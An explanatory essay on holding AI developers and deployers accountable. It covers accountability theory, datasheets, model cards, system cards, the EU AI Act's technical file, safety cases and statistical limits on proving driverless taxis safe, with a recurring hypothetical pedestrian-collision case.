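# Documentation and independent auditing as means of holding AI developers and deployers accountable

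## What it means for an AI developer to be accountable

Regulators, companies and researchers use structured documentation and independent auditing to make the organisations behind AI systems answer for the harm those systems cause. These organisations include developers, which build or train AI systems, and deployers, which put them to use. A company that builds and runs its own driverless taxis is both a developer and a deployer. Structured documentation follows a fixed template so that readers can find and compare information. One example is a short standard description of a model's uses and limits. In an audit, people who did not build the system examine it, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and report their findings.

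The idea of accountability began with record-keeping and checking. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, traces the word to England under William I, who in 1085 required property holders to render a count of what they owned. Royal agents assessed and listed the returns. By the early twelfth century, the crown governed through central audits and accounts given twice a year. The direction has since reversed, and citizens now expect the authorities to account to them.

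### An actor, a forum and a duty to explain

Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that "accountability" had become a catch-all term for good intentions, and he defined it narrowly. In his definition, one party (the actor) must explain and justify its actions to another (the forum). The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face good or bad consequences.

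The International Telecommunication Union gives the example of a self-driving car with nobody in it that hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, with no witnesses. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, retell it to show why investigators would need the car's own data. In Bovens's terms, the company that runs the car is an actor, and a regulator or a court could be its forum. The company is accountable if it has to tell that forum what the car detected and why the company let the car drive there, if the forum can question it about weak points in its account, and if it can face consequences for a bad answer.

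For Bovens, accountability requires that consequences be possible, but a forum that hears a good account need not punish anybody. He avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen often have no power to punish but still obtain redress, sometimes because a parliament acts on their findings. The duty to explain can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. This rule is lenient when applied to AI companies, because Bovens had in mind European public bodies, which answer to ministers and ultimately to voters. A private developer has no minister above it, and Bovens doubts that looser forums, such as interest groups and public panels, can always judge or sanction anyone.

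Responsibility is one of four related ideas that are easy to confuse with accountability. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, distinguishes three senses of it. A scientist who drops a tube of toxin because a fly gets in her eye is causally responsible for the deaths that follow. If she drops it on purpose, she is also morally responsible. In either case, she had a role responsibility to keep the laboratory safe. None of these three senses requires anyone to be in a position to question her. An engineer who mislabelled pictures of pedestrians may share responsibility for Molly's injury even if nobody ever asks her about it, while a chief executive who never saw the pictures has to explain them to a regulator.

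Legal liability is a duty to compensate someone for a loss. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes liable parties, who step forward to compensate for a harm, from accountable parties, who step forward to answer for it. If the taxi company pays Molly's parents under a settlement that keeps the facts secret, it has met its liability without explaining what happened.

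Accountability requires a forum, which transparency alone does not provide. A developer that posts its test results online for anyone to read has not given an account if no particular body has the standing to question those results.

Explainability is the degree to which a system supports an intelligible reason for what it did. Software might show that the car's vision model mistook Molly for a shadow, which is useful but does not reveal who approved the model for use at dusk. Omeiza and colleagues write of the vehicle itself giving an account to those who ask for one. This differs from Bovens's usage, since a car has no conduct to justify and nothing to lose. The car's output is evidence, but the company must still answer for what happened.

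### Four barriers

Even a forum with full powers may find nobody to question. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that computers pose to accountability. In the 2022 paper, Cooper, Nissenbaum and their colleagues ask what happens to each barrier when a system learns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

The barrier of many hands arises because so many people contribute to a computer system. Nissenbaum found it at several levels: companies in which no one person makes every decision, separate teams and outside suppliers who write separate modules, programs that depend on other programs, and hardware whose failures look like faults in the code. Machine learning adds more stages. Some people frame the task and choose the data. Others pick a type of model, train it many times and keep the version that scores best, and others monitor it in use.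 Harm can start at any of these points, even the choice of random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Many builders also adapt a general-purpose model from another company to a narrow job, which adds that company's contributors to their own. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through all these contributions as a solvable technical problem, but they assert this more than they show it.

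The second barrier to accountability is the idea of "bugs". Programmers have long described bugs as a natural hazard of large systems, which implies that nobody is responsible for them. Machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, because a trained model makes some errors by its statistical nature, and engineers distrust a model that makes none. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is right 94 per cent of the time. When it misses a tumour, its developer can reply that some misses were always to be expected. But what counts as unavoidable changes as debugging tools improve, and an error once seen as bad luck starts to look like negligence.

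Another excuse is to blame the computer, which Nissenbaum likened to blaming the bullet in a shooting. In the subtler modern form, a developer cites the model's known error rate as if it were a fact of nature, even though people decided what rate to accept. The developer can also switch between this excuse and the previous one. If a patient refuses to accept the error rate as a reason for her missed tumour, the developer can call her case a bug. If she rejects that, the developer can say the model is performing within its specification.

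Nissenbaum's last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use click-through terms to disclaim liability for what the products do. Cooper and colleagues add that suppliers of AI systems now cite trade secrecy to turn away independent auditors, and that makers of automated machines shift blame to the person at the controls. As a remedy, Cooper and colleagues propose strict liability for whoever could best have prevented the harm, so that a victim need not prove fault.

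These arguments all rest on examples, some of them invented, and don't show how often each barrier has stopped an inquiry. In one encouraging precedent, many computer scientists traced discrimination in models to biased training data and worked to correct for it, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or an unavoidable product of the mathematics.

### The responsibility gap

The barriers mostly make it hard to identify the people who should be held accountable. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) made the more radical claim that with machines that learn, there may be no such person.

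Matthias starts from the premise that a person can fairly be blamed only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between courses of action. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who meets that condition, because it specifies what the machine will do and so transfers control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down a house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. Machines that learn disrupt this transfer of control. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that keeps adapting to the flow of passengers and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which does great harm to his business. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Better engineering would not have removed the risk either, since a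 machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Society can either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or acknowledge that nobody can justly be blamed for some of their actions.

Matthias weakens his own argument in a footnote, where he allows that the maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. That concession extends to other decisions people control, including whether to release a machine whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, how long to test it, where it may run and what to tell its users. His argument also fits best where a machine keeps learning in use. A developer that freezes a model before release can at least test the exact version it ships, although the opacity of neural networks, which Matthias also stresses, limits what the tests will reveal.

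Maximilian Kiener (2024) argues the opposite in *AI and Responsibility*, claiming that AI leaves us with too many responsible people. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Most people would think the driver callous if he said that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer even though he did nothing wrong. Kiener draws from this a sufficient condition for what he calls strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type.

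This condition can apply to a driverless car. Carol writes software that speeds the car up when its sensors detect a clear road, but the sensors occasionally mistake a short gap in fog for one. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither choice alone would cause a crash, but one foggy day the two together do. Carol and Dan must both answer for the crash because each contributed to it and had a duty to guard against crashes. So must any testers, designers and executives who meet the same condition. Kiener admits that this creates a dilemma, since nobody can call all of these people to account and picking out a few would be arbitrary.

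Kiener presents his view as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. A critic can object that answerability without fault is not real responsibility, or that blame is still missing. Kiener replies that blame can wait until an inquiry has shown whether anyone was at fault. That seems to be enough for accountability in Bovens's sense, because a forum needs someone with a duty to explain but does not need to know in advance who was at fault.

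The dilemma also has a practical solution. Bovens lists four strategies for dealing with many hands: hold the organisation to account, let its head answer for everyone, make any member answer for the whole, or judge each person on their own contribution. He considers the last the fairest, but courts and administrative bodies often hold the organisation accountable, which spares them from first working out who did what. Matthias himself now stresses corporate power, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

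Kiener's reply does not include a way to test the answers. His lorry driver may fulfil the duty by saying that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. If the company whose car hit Molly said the same, a regulator would want to know whether it was true.

### Who does the checking

Auditors, regulators and investigators all help hold AI developers accountable, but their powers differ. An auditor examines a system or a company and reports what it finds. A third-party auditor is neither the developer nor the developer's customer, and it normally has no power to act on its findings. A regulator sets or enforces rules. An investigator works out what happened in a particular accident.

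In the United States, separate federal agencies regulate vehicle safety and investigate crashes independently. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can demand data from manufacturers, investigate defects and order recalls. The independent investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), publishes a finding of probable cause, which does not decide legal liability, and can recommend changes but cannot order them. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the NTSB could publicly explain the crash and recommend changes, but it depended on others to make them. Omeiza and colleagues mention that the NTSB has also asked for better event data recording in automated vehicles. Much like Bovens's ombudsman, the NTSB can help hold a company to account, provided that someone else imposes the consequences.

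### The argument for records and audits

The case for relying on documentation and auditing comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. Developers and deployers keep true and adequate records.
2. After a harm, the records reach an outsider.
3. Outsiders can find the causes from the records.
4. Someone competent and independent can check the developer's claims.
5. A forum can attach consequences to a named party.

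Conclusion: outsiders can make developers and deployers answer for harm.

American Scientist (2017) printed a set of principles from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. One of them calls for records of models, data and decisions, so that an audit is possible where someone suspects harm. It does not specify who acts on the audit. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, has a broader view of accountability, which includes establishing facts, assigning causes, applying standards to conduct, and having the capacity to sanction it.

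Molly's case shows why each premise matters. If the company kept no record of what the car detected, investigators would have to rely on the damaged car, the child's injuries and the company's word. A false record could be worse than none, because it would lead them to the wrong cause. If the company kept a perfect log but showed it to nobody outside, its engineers might learn what went wrong and even fix it, but no outsider could ask them informed questions.

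Suppose instead that the log is disclosed but nobody can trace the collision to a cause, perhaps because the fault lies in a neural network. Some accountability would remain, since a court could still award compensation under strict liability and a regulator could still ask whether the company had tested enough. But neither could say with confidence which supplier's component failed or what change would prevent another collision.

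An independent check is still needed after the log is out and the cause of the crash is known. Before the crash, the company made claims, for instance that the car was safe enough to put on the road, and the log of one collision cannot settle a claim about thousands of journeys. Unless someone independent examines the evidence for that claim, the forum must take it on trust. And if the facts are all established but no forum can act on them, the public learns what happened to Molly and the company carries on as before.

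The conclusion needs all five premises, so modest weaknesses compound. If each premise independently held in 90% of cases, all five would hold together in about 59%. Real failures are probably not independent. Bovens observes that actors anticipate a forum's verdict and adjust their conduct beforehand. By the same mechanism, a company that expects no consequences has less reason to keep careful records.

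## Documents that describe a system: datasheets, model cards and technical files

The argument's first premise is that developers and deployers keep true and adequate records. Whether they do depends partly on what they are asked to record. Until about 2018, machine learning had no standard form for describing a dataset or a model, but researchers, companies and legislators have since produced several. These documents describe a system in advance, unlike logs, which record what it did in use.

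### Datasheets for datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the creators of a dataset write a datasheet for it by answering questions in seven groups. The idea comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply even the simplest component with a datasheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

In the motivation section of a datasheet, the dataset's creators state why they made it and who paid for it. Under composition, they say what each item represents, how many items there are, whether the items fairly represent some larger set, and any known errors. If the data concerns people, they also say how it divides into subgroups, such as age bands. The collection section covers how and when they gathered the data, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people in it consented. The next section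 covers cleaning and labelling, including whether the raw data still exists. Under uses, the creators name tasks that nobody should use the dataset for. Distribution covers licences and other restrictions, and maintenance covers who corrects errors and whether old versions stay available.

After a system causes harm, the datasheet's answers on composition and labelling matter most. A regulator investigating the car that hit Molly could ask how many of the images used to train its vision model showed children at dusk, and who checked the labels. If the datasheet showed almost none, the regulator could ask why the company trained a street detector on that data.

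Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read every question before collecting any data, while they could still change their plans. They advised against automating the answers, because filling in the datasheet is supposed to make people think. When they tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies, they found that teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics if these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced questions about compliance with factual ones. This second change probably helps accountability too, because a regulator can check a factual answer such as "we notified everyone in the photographs by email in May", whereas "we comply with data protection law" is an opinion.

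They did not claim too much for the result. A datasheet, they wrote, is not meant to verify or prove what a dataset contains.

### Model cards

A model card documents a trained model, much as a datasheet documents a dataset. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a one- to two-page record with nine sections. The right-hand column below shows how the developer of a hypothetical pedestrian detector might fill them in.

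| Section | What the developer writes | Entry for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Builder, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Version 2.1, March 2026 |
| Intended use | Uses and users in mind, and uses out of scope | City streets; not motorways |
| Factors | People, equipment and surroundings that could affect performance | Age of pedestrian, camera, lighting, rain |
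| Metrics | Measures of error and the decision threshold | Share of pedestrians missed at a stated threshold |
| Evaluation data | Test sets and the reasons for choosing them | 10,000 pedestrians in images from two cities |
| Training data | The same detail where possible, or at least the mix of groups | 12% children |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | Miss rate for children in low light |
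| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks to life, steps to reduce them | A missed pedestrian may die |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in testing and advice to users | No tests in snow |

The threshold listed under metrics is the minimum confidence at which the software counts a shape as a person. If the developer lowers it, the detector misses fewer people but mistakes more shadows for people, which makes the car brake unnecessarily. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the threshold is reported with it.

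The factors section is the most useful part of a model card for an inquiry. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to list the factors likely to affect performance, then the factors they report results for, and to explain any difference. Their example card, for a model that detects smiles, names lighting, camera type, race and skin type as potentially relevant but gives results only for gender and age, because no public dataset of smiling faces had labels for the other factors. An outsider can use such an entry to ask which conditions the developer expected to matter, which ones it tested, and why it left out the rest. The answers can help establish whether the developer overlooked a condition, such as children at dusk, or considered it and skipped the test, which would be a different failure to answer for.

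The training data section is the weakest part of a model card. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the data may be proprietary, and in that case they ask only for basic facts about the groups in it.

### What a single average hides

Suppose the detector misses 300 of the 10,000 pedestrians in its test, an overall miss rate of 3%. The invented figures below break this result down.

| | Adults | Children | All ages |
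|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 80 of 8,000 (1%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 120 of 9,000 (1.3%) |
| Low light | 120 of 800 (15%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |
| All lighting | 200 of 8,800 (2.3%) | 100 of 1,200 (8.3%) | 300 of 10,000 (3%) |

The detector misses children in low light at ten times its average rate. Separate results for lighting and for age would not have shown this, because the highest miss rate in the right-hand column is 18% and the highest in the bottom row is 8.3%. This is why Mitchell and colleagues ask for results on combinations of factors.

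The average also depends on the mix of pedestrians in the test, nine in ten of whom appear in daylight. If the miss rates in daylight and low light stayed the same, the software would miss nearly 10% of pedestrians overall for a taxi company that encounters half of them in low light.

Figures for small groups are uncertain, so Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals. With 200 children in low light, the 95% interval for the 30% miss rate runs from about 24% to 37%. If the developer had tested only 20 children and the system had missed six, it would run from about 15% to 52%. A miss is a failure on one image, and a moving car takes many images every second and usually has other sensors, so a 30% miss rate does not mean that a car would hit three children in ten.

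Still, a taxi company that read this card before buying the detector would have known enough to keep its cars off the road after sunset, slow them near schools, or add lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark. After the collision with Molly, a regulator could ask which of these precautions the company took and why it did not take the others. If the card gave only the 3%, the company could truthfully say that it did not know. The regulator would then turn to the developer, whose card lists lighting and age as factors that matter, and ask why the card gives no results for them.

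### System cards

Laboratories that build large general-purpose models now publish much longer versions of the model card, often called "system cards". The name fits because the public uses a model together with the filters, instructions and monitoring around it, and its safety depends on all of them. Free Systems' website *Model Cards* indexes 28 of these documents from nine laboratories, for models released between April 2025 and September 2026. It lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 28,000 words.

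System cards have no common template, so each laboratory chooses its own headings. Most cards report what the model can do, whether it has dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons, how it behaved when testers tried to provoke it, and which safeguards the laboratory added. The nearest thing to an agreed list of fields is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), in which academics score companies on what they disclose. The index checks whether a developer has published the risks it considered, the results of its risk tests, the names of outside evaluators, and the level of risk it treats as a threshold. It also checks whether the developer has matched each safeguard to a risk and measured how well the safeguard works.

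An outsider can use a card like that to ask what the laboratory knew about a danger when it released the model, and which safeguard it was relying on. If criminals later use the model for a kind of fraud that the laboratory had tested for, the card shows that the laboratory foresaw the problem. A laboratory that also argues from its results that the system is safe enough to release has begun to write a safety case, which is a different kind of document.

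The lack of fixed headings is a serious weakness because a laboratory can leave out a test that went badly, and readers cannot tell whether it withheld the result or never ran the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that results on responsible AI benchmarks, such as those for fairness, rarely appear for the most advanced models.

### The EU technical file

Article 11 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (roughly, the company that puts it on the market under its own name) to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on sale, and to keep that documentation up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents.

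The provider first describes the system's purpose, version and hardware, and includes the instructions for use. It then explains how it built the system, including the main design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises for, which parts came from other companies, where the training data came from and who labelled it. The annex uses the word "datasheets" for the description of the data. The provider must describe its tests and include reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also state how accurate the system is for the specific groups of people it will be used on, which unintended outcomes are foreseeable, and how humans will oversee the system. The file also covers risk management, later changes, the technical standards applied, the formal declaration that the system conforms to the law, and a plan for monitoring the system after sale.

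Much of this repeats the datasheet and the model card, but the signature is new. It lets an authority ask a named person why they signed off a test, which partly overcomes the barrier of many hands. The list of foreseeable outcomes matters too, because a provider that listed a danger cannot later claim it was unforeseeable. The provider must keep the file for ten years and hand it over when an authority gives reasons for asking, but the public has no right to see it.

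None of this binds anyone yet. The duties for most high-risk systems would have started on 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives both dates, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists technical documentation among the postponed duties.

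Article 11 will mostly not apply to driverless taxis, even after 2028, because Article 2 leaves vehicles largely to separate EU law on type approval. Under that law, authorities must approve a vehicle model before its maker can sell it.

### How fully developers fill in the templates

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), covered Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. Of the 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022, 32,111 (about 43%) had cards. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

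The researchers then searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in. About 74% of cards described training, but only 17.4% had a section on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation, or how well the model works. Only 2% had an environmental section, and model-building software had written most of these automatically. Even among the 100 most downloaded models, only 39% of cards covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

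When developers did report results, they tended to give one figure for the whole test set, the practice that hid the 30% in the pedestrian example. Only 8.1% of the completed sections on uses warned against particular misuses. Sections other than those on training and environmental impact were also becoming rarer.

These numbers come from a keyword search, which can miss a section with an unusual heading and does not test whether the text it finds is true. The data is also four years old, and many models on Hugging Face are hobby projects that nobody will use in a car or a hospital. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller and more recent study, gives higher figures. It examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60% of them. More than 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but only about 20% had anything on interpretability, meaning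 how a person could understand the model's decisions. In both samples, developers wrote more often about how they built a model than about where it might fail.

For the third edition of the Transparency Index, in December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 major AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. The average score was about 41, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had memorised the answer. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the project.

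The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall overstates the change because the team replaced many indicators and raised the standard for others. The drop in participation is a clearer sign of trouble. In 2024, 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, but only 30% did in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still came third overall.

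The Index measures what companies publish, so a company with a low score may still have excellent records that it shows to nobody. The scores are therefore only indirect evidence about the first premise, and bear more on the second, about whether records reach an outsider. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can publish most of this information and stay in business, which weakens the excuse that disclosure is impractical. But IBM and the companies that came second and third sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do.

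### Whether anyone reads them

A complete card does no good if the deployer never opens it. The evidence on readers is much thinner than the evidence on writers.

The most direct test of datasheets is Karen Boyd's *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021). Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while using it to solve a task. Eleven of them also received a datasheet. Those engineers opened it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The result is encouraging, but the group was small, the engineers knew a researcher was listening, and noticing a problem is easier than asking a manager to delay a launch.

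Liang and colleagues tested whether detailed model cards increase downloads. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team then compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models. In one batch, of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other, of 26, they rose by about 2%, the same as in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch.

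Even if the 29% figure is right, it is weak evidence about accountability. A card may draw more people to a model by reassuring them, without telling them anything they would act on. The trial did not measure whether anyone avoided an unsuitable use, as a deployer in Molly's case needed to do.

Other researchers have tried to help developers write better model cards instead. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found a wide gap between published cards and what Mitchell and colleagues had proposed, and tested a tool that prompts data scientists to complete the card while they build the model. This may help data scientists who forget to document something, but it will not help much when a company would rather withhold the information.

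### Vague, selective and late answers

A developer can complete every field of a template and still tell the reader almost nothing. It can write that "performance may vary in challenging lighting", which is true of any camera, or report results for adults by skin type and leave out children. It can also publish the card weeks after release, when customers have already built the model into their products. Liang and colleagues point out that nobody reviews a model card before publication as referees review a scientific paper. Mitchell and colleagues, who also wanted outside audits, admitted at the start that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and that no standard was likely to prevent misleading cards soon.

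A written statement is useful even when its writer is dishonest, because it records what the company said and when. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) calls for verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence and then hold a developer to.

Suppose the developer of the pedestrian detector signed a model card in March stating that the detector missed fewer than 5% of children in low light, and investigators later find a test report from February with a figure of 30%. They can prove that the card was false and that the company had the means to know. Without the card, the company could say that it never promised anything about children. If the card had given the true figure, the deployer would have to explain why it ran its cars at dusk. Leaving the figure out would also count against the developer, since the template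 has a field for it.

This reply holds only for specific statements, because no test report can contradict "performance may vary". A company that knows its words may be used against it in court has a reason to be vague. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet can expose its creators to legal risk, and the product teams that avoided the legal questions may have recognised this. The possibility of use in court makes documents useful after a harm, but it also discourages candour when they are written, at least while completing them is voluntary. A template that requires a number for each group, as the pedestrian table does, leaves less room for vagueness than one that asks for a paragraph about limitations. Annex IV requires accuracy by group and signed test reports, so it could work better than voluntary cards once it applies, although nobody can yet point to a case where it has.

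A model card's date matters as much as its signature. Liang and colleagues consider it an advantage that developers can update a card at any time, but someone investigating an accident needs the version that the deployer could have read beforehand. One of Mitchell and colleagues' example cards covers versions 1 and 5 of a model that scores comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. If the developer had kept only the latest results online, someone whose comment version 1 had wrongly flagged would have found only the improved results. Outsiders can recover old versions of cards on Hugging Face, which stores each card's edit history, but a company that posts a card on its own website can replace it at any time without keeping the old version public.

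Proving a contradiction also requires a second document. In the example, the false model card is public, but the February test report is stored on the developer's computers, so the case against the company depends on someone having the power to obtain the report.

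## Safety cases and self-certification

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has to address whether a level of risk is acceptable, whereas a model card can report that a detector misses 3% of pedestrians without saying whether 3% is good enough. The argument starts with a top claim, such as "this taxi is safe enough to carry passengers in this district", and breaks it down into sub-claims that would together establish it. Each sub-claim comes with evidence and an explanation of why that evidence is enough. A reviewer can dispute the evidence or the reasoning, or accept every sub-claim and point to a danger that none of them covers. After a crash, investigators can look for the claim that turned out to be false and ask who accepted it.

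Several industries adopted safety cases after disasters. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) cites the inquiry into Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where 167 people died in 1988. Britain then required offshore platform operators to submit safety cases to a regulator.

The best-known standard for automated vehicles is UL 4600, from the US standards body Underwriters Laboratories. It defines a safety case much as above, and adds that the argument must be compelling, comprehensible and valid. UL 4600 gives a minimum list of topics to cover, including routine ones such as recharging, towing and maintenance, but developers decide how to construct and lay out the argument.

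### A small safety case and its weak points

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in ten square kilometres of a city, at up to 30 miles an hour, day and night but never in snow. Its top claim is that the taxis will seriously injure people no more often than average human drivers would over the same distance. The figures below are invented, and the detector is the one from the model card example.

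| Sub-claim | Evidence | Where a reviewer would attack |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi stays within its area and conditions | 500 trips, none of which left the area or began in snow | Snow can start halfway through a trip |
| It detects people in time to stop | The camera software misses 3% of pedestrians, and lidar provides a second check | The software misses 30% of children in low light |
| It avoids collisions when other people make mistakes | 5,000 simulated emergencies, with fewer collisions than a model of an attentive human | The company chose the emergencies, and none began with a mistake by the taxi |
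| It stops safely when a part fails | 200 trials with one sensor switched off | Two sensors can fail together, and a stopped taxi can block an ambulance |
| Its road record supports all this | 1 million miles with a safety driver on board and no serious injury | The safety driver may have prevented crashes, and a million miles is too few |

The company might defend the second sub-claim by pointing out that lidar works in the dark. If the lidar misses 10% of the same children, and the two sensors' misses are unrelated, both will miss only 3% of the children (30% of 10%). But a child half-hidden by a parked van is hard for either sensor to detect, and if their misses coincide, both could miss as many as 10%. The reviewer should therefore ask for a test with both sensors running.

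The taxi could be dangerous even if every sub-claim were true, because the table doesn't cover what the taxi does after it hits someone or who maintains the brakes. A list of required topics, like the one in UL 4600, helps catch such omissions. The reviewer could also reject the top claim as too weak, since the average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones.

### Waymo's approach and its outside review

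Favarò and colleagues describe how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, builds its safety case. The top claim in the case is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Under the international standard Waymo follows, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. Nobody can measure that directly, so Waymo sets acceptance criteria, each with a measurable target. It applies them to hazards in the vehicle's design (such as a blind spot between sensors), in its driving (such as passing too close to a cyclist) and in the running of the service (such as a stranger getting into the car).

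Waymo then argues, for each of its test methods, that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the cars meet it. One method tests how well the software avoids a collision after another road user does something surprising. The software has to do at least as well as a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the road, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that this test does not cover conflicts the car itself starts, so the safety case needs other methods for those.

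A paper on Waymo's safety case describes itself as a methods paper, not a results paper. It includes the template for the company's argument but not the completed safety case, so outsiders can judge the method but not check whether the cars met a particular target.

Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited how it manages its safety case. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. According to Waymo, the auditors found that the programme followed guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard that covers safety cases.

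This is good evidence that Waymo follows an orderly procedure, but weaker evidence that its cars are safe. Waymo does not report that the auditors repeated any tests or reached their own view on the top claim. How far anyone can rely on an audit depends on the level of assurance it provides. Favarò and colleagues themselves note that a well-made argument does not imply a good driving system.

### How many miles are enough

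A million miles without a serious injury sounds reassuring, but a short calculation shows how little it establishes. Let *p* be the chance of a failure in one trial, here a mile of driving, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

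e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, at least one failure would have occurred more than 95% of the time.

For the invented taxi company, the bound is 3 serious-injury crashes per million miles. The benchmark Waymo uses for human drivers on comparable city streets is about 0.21 per million miles. The company's clean record is therefore compatible with its taxis being 14 times as dangerous as human drivers. The company would need about 14 million clean miles to support its top claim.

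Deaths are rarer still, so ruling out a high rate takes far more driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made the best-known estimate in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. One fatal crash would raise the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test driving alone. Developers also need other evidence, such as simulations and tests on closed tracks, and an argument that it applies to driving on public roads.

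By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of about 58), and 82% fewer crashes involving any injury.

The gap is too large to be due to chance. The 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human benchmark is right, the true reduction is at least about 85%.

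The benchmark is the less certain part of the comparison. Waymo's researchers derive it from police reports, leave out freeways, and adjust for the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. For crashes with any injury, they also raise the human figure because an estimated 32% of such crashes are never reported to the police. They make no such correction for serious injuries. Without the correction, the 82% reduction would still be large, at about 74%. In a September 2026 post, Waymo calls the data "unequivocal" and puts the number of people spared injury at 841 or more. That number is less certain than it looks because it is the difference between a count of real crashes and an estimate of what human drivers would have done.

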